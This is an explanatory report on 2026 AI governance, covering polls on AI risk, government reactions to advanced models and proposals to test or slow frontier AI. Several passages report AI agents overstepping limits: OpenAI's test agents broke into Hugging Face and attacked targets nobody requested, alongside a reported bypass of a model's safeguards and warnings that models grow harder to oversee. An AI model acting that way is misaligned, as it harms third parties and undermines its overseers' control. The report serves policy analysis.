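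Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is better than most because it mentions a downside, though the downside is for AI development and not for the respondent. The same poll also shows that a single question can miss part of what people want. 69% of respondents thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down. At least 46% of respondents (77 + 69 − 100) therefore held both views, which are compatible if China slows down too but much harder to reconcile if it doesn't.

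Polls about danger need the same care. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A politician could cite the first result to support a treaty on superintelligence and the second to support tougher criminal law.

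Few Americans trust AI companies or politicians to deal with AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In AP-NORC's, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while the Democrats and Republicans were each trusted by a little over a fifth. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, notes that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent but that they disagree about who should do it. People who support regulation in a poll may therefore still oppose any particular regulator.

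### What happens when people hear the arguments

Poll answers about superintelligence are mostly first reactions, and people might answer differently after hearing the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

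The audience's average estimate of the chance that largely unimpeded AI development would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and this group's confidence also rose more than any other group's. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered it.

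In 2023 the median AI researcher answered 5% to a very similar question. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, half of those present aren't in the results, the speaker co-wrote the study, and no second audience heard a sceptic for comparison. If an hour can move newcomers this far, a good speaker on the other side might move them back, and their new confidence doesn't show that they would resist.

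People with technical knowledge seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found no significant change in the beliefs of people with machine learning training or experience after they read short texts about AI risk. Knowing about policy doesn't necessarily increase support for it either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical study of public attitudes, found that people interested in AI knew more about the European Union's rules, but that support for legal regulation depended mainly on whether people thought current efforts went far enough.

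Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot, brief them and let them discuss a question over days or months. In 2024 the Belgian government had 60 residents spend three weekends discussing European AI policy in general. On advanced AI specifically, there are more proposals for assemblies than results from them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a worldwide assembly, independent of companies and governments, to consider how fast development should go. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring such assemblies into international AI governance, was still designing its assembly model in September 2026.

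Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more detailed plan in which a hundred randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Experts from government and industry would compile the study materials, which is a weakness because they could influence the decision. A useful trial would give different panels briefings from different authors and compare the panels' conclusions with those of similar people who had no briefing.

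### The November elections and the data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

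The local votes show that some people oppose AI's physical expansion enough to act on it, but they are poor evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Opponents complained about utility bills, water and air pollution. Someone who hopes for superintelligence can still object to a noisy building near home, and someone who fears it might vote for the building because of the tax revenue. Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder* lists another local objection, that data centres create few permanent jobs and may help to eliminate others. The ballots also took place only where there was already a dispute, so these voters don't represent the country. A company that loses a vote in one town can often build in another, with no effect on what its models can do.

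The congressional results are even harder to interpret. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Many voters also saw little difference between the parties on AI, so those who wanted to slow it down often had no obvious way to vote for that. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans answered "about the same" on AI regulation, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

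In March, Quinnipiac University found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. People can find a chatbot useful and still want the government to restrict its successors, so disapproval alone is unlikely to drive away enough customers to slow the companies.

### What public understanding is for

One argument for spreading awareness is that decisions about superintelligence would affect everyone and so need public consent. A pause, a merger of private laboratories into a state project or a treaty with China would burden people who never chose it. If voters first heard of the problem when the government announced its answer, many would suspect a trick, and they would have some reason to because trust in companies and parties is so low. Rose argues that leaders should treat public anxiety as a way to shape policy and give it legitimacy, rather than as an obstacle.

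Public understanding could also save time in an emergency. In some of the countries that acted early during Covid, people remembered an earlier epidemic and already knew why officials were checking passengers. A government that had to spend two months persuading people that an AI emergency was real would use up a sixth of the one-year crunch time that Ajeya Cotra describes. Voters' views also influence politicians. *When Will AI Transform Society?* raises the possibility that governments will spend too little on long-term safety if the public considers transformative AI unlikely.

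Alarm could also backfire, because some people may decide that nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told a reporter that he expected self-driving lorries to take his job, mentioned the film *Terminator*, and added that he had no way to control any of it (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Research on other dangers gives some reassurance. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles and found that frightening messages tend to change attitudes and behaviour, and work better when they include advice on what to do. Such advice is easy to give about smoking, but someone worried about superintelligence can write to a legislator or vote without being able to avoid the danger personally. Fatalism is therefore a more plausible concern here than in most public health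 campaigns.

So far, polarisation over AI in the US appears limited. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) report, based on a survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025, found that AI was not a polarised issue. A year later, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI. That agreement may not last. Trump opposes a slowdown, and Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. If party leaders make the pace of AI a test of party loyalty, some voters will adopt their party's position, and wider awareness of AI might then make compromise harder.

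Poor laws are the more immediate danger, because frightened people push for whatever measures they can get. A town can block a data centre but can't require a company to test its models, so residents use zoning even when they are angry about something else. National politicians are similarly tempted to pass a law that sounds strong before they have worked out how to enforce it. Better options need to be ready while people are paying attention, because that attention may fade quickly, as it did after Hiroshima.

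These objections apply to campaigns that only frighten people, but much less to explaining in advance what a government might do. Most voters would be better prepared if they knew who can order a company to stop using a dangerous model, what evidence the order would require, and how it would end. They don't need to understand recursive self-improvement or have an opinion about 2027.

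## How governments and companies have reacted to sudden advances in AI

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, using export law that nobody had applied to the users of an AI model before. This was one of several times that year when officials and company leaders had to react quickly to an advance in AI. Because these episodes had real consequences, they are better evidence than tabletop exercises about whether existing institutions can keep up. But there are only a few, and most involve one American administration that was already in a dispute with one of the companies.

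### Mythos and the June executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to secure the most important software first.

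Governments took about eight weeks to respond. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to use Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order on AI the next day, 56 days after Mythos was announced. The White House had postponed the signing from 21 May after pressure from the industry, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed up to 30. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft and called the change "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back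 AI executive order*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

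The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on time, but didn't publish it. On 9 September a group of organisations asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). There are good reasons to hide the details of a test for dangerous hacking abilities, but not the whole framework. De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the US government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that trigger export controls, while keeping its own methods of assessment classified.

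Much of the remaining work had little to do with the order. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the new bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching all the flaws that such models can find. This work depends on software maintainers, who also have other work.

The eight-week delay was acceptable mainly because Anthropic had chosen to hold the model back. If a developer had released an equally capable model for anyone to download, a framework for reviewing models before release would have come too late to cover it.

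### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. The next day, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dario Amodei wrote that the country needed to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" and called for compulsory testing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

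The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one vulnerability, and every other model the company tested could do the same, including small and older models. Anthropic's account is more specific and easier to check, but the company chose and ran the tests itself.

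According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so the government already knew about the model.

The legal basis was shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export. The user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which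 suggests that existing law didn't already cover it. Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

Four days before the letter, an article in Just Security had argued that courts would immediately frustrate any compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Commerce did cite a statute. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. An emergency measure this short can easily end before a court decides whether it was legal.

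The controls lasted 18 days, and users got Fable back on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result "a fragile truce".

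OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a general release on 8 July. OpenAI plausibly had the two-week action against Anthropic in mind, but nobody outside the company can be sure. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, and that the voluntary framework is voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress, a critic of Trump, concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too.

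The episode is hard to generalise from because Anthropic was already fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's decision in February to designate it a "supply chain risk". The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the Commerce Department could have ended speculation about its motives by publishing what the threat was and how a company could remove it.

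### Four answers to a call for slower progress

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over it, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. Then, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down.

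Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI could begin without waiting for legislation or the antitrust exemption Amodei wanted. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX also develops AI, said Amodei was right. Such agreement among competitors was rare, but it covered less than the headlines implied. Altman explained that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that AI progress would remain rapid.

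Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. He also dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*. He was unlikely to support a slowdown because he sees the lead over China as the main issue.

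Sacks took a position between the two. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier". He argued that if their unreleased models were really dangerous, they should slow down themselves and not seek special treatment from regulators. The investor Michael Burry was more suspicious, and suggested that established companies wanted to hold back competitors and could use talk of danger to excite investors.

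On 18 September, six days after the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slower development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit may well fail, but it exposes a gap in Sacks's advice. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, and agreeing with them to slow down together may be illegal.

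Altman's answer covers steps a company can take alone, such as giving evaluators access, but not a joint slowdown. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Agencies can issue guidance without Congress, so guidance is probably the quickest way to find out what is allowed.

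### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's name refers to AI in general and doesn't imply that superintelligence is close.

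IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes an accord with four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page accord cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the event but did not sign.

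The White House announced deadlines for the AI accord on 3 December, more than two months after the signing. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company must form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, 93 days after the signing. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January, 124 days after the signing. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. They could use that time to help write good standards, but they could also spend their first weeks checking whatever each company already does.

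This is fast for a voluntary agreement among fierce competitors, but the accord defines no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The Cato Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, complains that no agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep their promises and that no threshold defines a failure. Companies could still face severe consequences, because Emil Michael, vice chair of the administration's new AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

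That task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report should arrive around the same time as the companies' standards.

### Three dismissals and the outside evaluators

Ten days after OpenAI signed the accord, it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated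 Press reported these accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and outsiders have no good way to tell which is accurate.

The dispute matters for outside evaluation whoever is right. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews with employees. Staff know which benchmarks are misleading and which internal forecasts their colleagues believe, and an evaluator who sees only documents may never think to ask about these things. If employees fear that speaking frankly could end their careers, evaluators will learn less, even with full formal access. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

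Companies have secrets worth protecting, including some that would help a rival or a hostile government build dangerous models faster, so an employer can't let each researcher decide alone what to reveal. But it could write down beforehand what staff may tell an evaluator, and name somebody outside the management chain to settle doubtful cases. None of the accord's four layers deals with this, and OpenAI used only an employer's ordinary power to dismiss people.

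### A request about cryptography

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

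This went better than the June episode in some ways. The companies came forward, the agency made a request, and nobody switched off a product that people were using. At their meeting on 3 December, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But banks and hospitals that depend on encryption have to take this on trust because the findings are secret. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may have its own reasons to want such discoveries kept secret.

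The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If that is right, the companies' restraint gives people time to replace weak encryption, and its value depends on whether they do so.

### Paris, the United Nations and Manchester

Three international initiatives came in November. On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and signatories can skip testing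 they judge inappropriate without breaking it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This target is not binding on any government.

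A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. His speech, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), commits Britain to seeking agreement on the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had called for in September, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drawback of this order is that Parliament can pass a law without foreign consent, while a compact needs the agreement of governments that have just declined to sign something weaker.

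### Who moved quickly, and how

| Response | How long it took | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview and shares it with defenders | In place when it announced the model | Its own decision |
| Executive order on early access to models | 56 days after the Mythos announcement | Presidential authority, voluntary for companies |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days after release | A private letter under export law |
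| OpenAI agrees to admit independent evaluators | Same day as Amodei's essay | A public promise |
| White House Accord | 17 days after the essay | A public promise, with a vague threat behind it |
| Minimum standards under the accord | Due 124 days after signing | The companies' own rules |
| Global framework that Guterres wants | Target of one year | Nothing yet |
| Comprehensive federal AI law | None as of October | Would need Congress and the president |

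Actions that one person or company could take alone took days or weeks, while those that needed many people's consent took months or have not happened, as MacAskill and Moorhouse would have expected. The wait for the June order would take up about 15% of Ajeya Cotra's one-year crunch time, and the wait for the accord's standards would take up a third. A framework that met Guterres's target would be ready as crunch time ended.

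By July, legislators in 46 US states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, and states including California, New York and Colorado had enacted rules on AI risks, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Members of Congress had proposed compulsory audits and reports of serious incidents. But a state can't easily deal with a national security problem, and Trump has tried to limit state AI laws.

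Part of the delay came from White House decisions, not from limits on how fast governments can work. The White House had an order nearly ready in May but put it off for 12 days. In August it had a finished framework but refused to release it. A new agency answering to the same president would not have changed either decision.

Faster responses were also not reliably better. The export controls were by far the quickest government response, and they came with the least public explanation. Officials who have no procedure for a case like this will use whatever power is immediately available, and such powers tend to be blunt because they were designed for another purpose.

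### Did existing institutions cope?

There is a fairly good case that existing institutions and laws coped with these episodes. None is known to have caused large-scale harm, and Fable returned with better safeguards in under three weeks. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models before release under agreements with companies. Developers could share unusually capable models with it a few weeks early without any new law. The institute also warns that a formal power to block models would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Older law helped too. Securities regulators require companies to disclose important risks to investors, and Anthropic publicly disclosed in a prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

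The June episode counts against this view in two ways. First, Fable had been through a government review before its release, so more testing of the same kind would not obviously have prevented the clash. Second, the institute fears that a licensing law would invite political abuse, but Commerce was able to block a model without one, under fewer limits than a carefully written law would probably contain.

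Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted, standard way to evaluate the security risks of frontier models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The Commerce Department could tell Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, but it had no obvious way to order the company to fix a problem within a week. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

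Any such law would need to define a serious flaw, and Anthropic has drafted part of a definition with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Companies have an interest in scoring their own flaws leniently, so the government or an independent body would have to do the scoring. But if both sides had agreed on a scale in May, they could have argued in June about the score, and a high enough score could have triggered a response they had already worked out.

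On this evidence, the United States needs new rules more than new organisations. CAISI had people who could test Fable's safeguards, and according to Anthropic they judged both the old and the new versions extraordinarily strong. But nobody had settled who could stop a model, on what evidence, for how long, or how the company could appeal. Congress could give those decisions to an existing agency. The case for a new institution is stronger internationally, where no body like CAISI has authority over every country and the past year has produced only promises.

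The episodes were also easier to handle than they might have been. Fable ran on servers that its maker controlled, so the company could switch it off in an evening. Nobody could do that with a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers. Outsiders, including officials and Amazon's researchers, could also test Fable. If a laboratory kept a much more capable model secret and used it only for its own research, a government might have no product to withdraw and no complaint like Amazon's to alert it to a problem.

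## Proposals to test, slow or stop the most advanced AI

The mildest of the main proposals would legally require powerful models to pass outside tests before release, and the most drastic would ban training stronger ones. Supporters of the different proposals disagree mainly about how much danger remains after a model passes its tests and whether rival countries would accept anything stricter than testing.

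### Tests before release

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on aviation safety. The essay appeared in June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable. A developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to let qualified outsiders test the model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism.

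Anthropic had previously asked for much less. In 2025 it backed laws in California and New York that make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules could easily have missed the real ones. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policy, and he warns that requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort. A law is also much harder to change than a company's policy. Publication was supposed to supply the evidence for better rules, and Amodei thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview provided conclusive evidence. Starting with publication is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma, though Amodei himself says governments' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

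A fixed computing threshold would go out of date quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result threefold a year. If that continues, in three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with a twenty-seventh of the computing power, and the law wouldn't apply to the new model. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to inspect more and more companies.

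The bigger gap is that the government could block only deployment, so a company could still use a dangerous model in its own laboratory, even to build the model's successor.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress as well as better tests. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought slowing down was basically impossible.

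His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a permanent team of outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its employees have. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and they report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. In effect there would be checkpoints, where a company waits until outsiders confirm that its safeguards have caught up.
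3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government support because some forms of coordination may be illegal. On the third, Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These aims are in tension, and China has shown little interest. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

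Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now believes that an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Evaluators need to see what is happening inside AI companies. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have given them some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Zvi also doubts that written risk reports will restrain a company that wants to evade them. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one as its own policy. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which also makes the evaluators' work more difficult.

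### A trigger: the waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Anthropic adopted a small version of this limit as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before such use, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

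The waiting period shows how a trigger works. The restriction is fixed in advance and takes effect when training ends, so nobody has to decide in a hurry whether the new model is dangerous before it applies. People can use the wait to find out, and a judgment that the model is dangerous would be a reason to extend the restriction.

The wait also limits how fast a self-improvement loop can run, because each model must be held back before it can be used to develop its successor. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow up to four to six. Any fixed wait would rule out the most extreme explosions in Ord's analysis, since the time between generations could not shrink towards zero. But a 14-day wait would barely slow development today, because companies take months to develop each model and can keep using the previous one in the meantime.

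The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he likens it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Under the version for Congress, the six waits would delay progress by at most 12 to 18 months, since work with older models would continue. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a wait long enough to satisfy Häggström might use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

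Companies could also evade the trigger by calling each new version of a model a minor update. They train models in stages and update them often, so the law would have to define when training ends and which models advance the frontier. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, provided the company didn't choose the evaluators.

Critics object to who is making these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the rules. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, shares Michael Burry's suspicion that such rules would help established companies shut others out. Le Pogam adds that Amodei has said a lot about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

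An equal delay for everyone preserves the leader's advantage, because a rival that is two months behind stays two months behind. But a delay only for models that advance the frontier falls mostly on the leader and lets others catch up. The objection is therefore stronger against standards that the companies draft together than against the waiting period. Still, investors don't seem to have expected much of a sacrifice. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

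### Plan A: a slower decade, with China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, starts with China, which comes last in Amodei's plan. The scenario describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

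In the scenario, several shocks like Mythos persuade a US president that nobody is in control while the race continues. China accepts a deal because it has similar fears and is losing the race. Both countries declare their data centres and stop training new models while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a rule of "total research transparency". As *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains, companies must reveal their algorithms and research, but the group advises against publishing the weights of the best models, since terrorists or secret projects could use them. The two governments jointly raise a ceiling on capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they stop at AI about as good as the top human experts and set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

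Neither government would have to trust the other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control who gets new ones. Inspectors would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large users of electricity, then move them to licensed data centres that the other country could audit. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the equipment's initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

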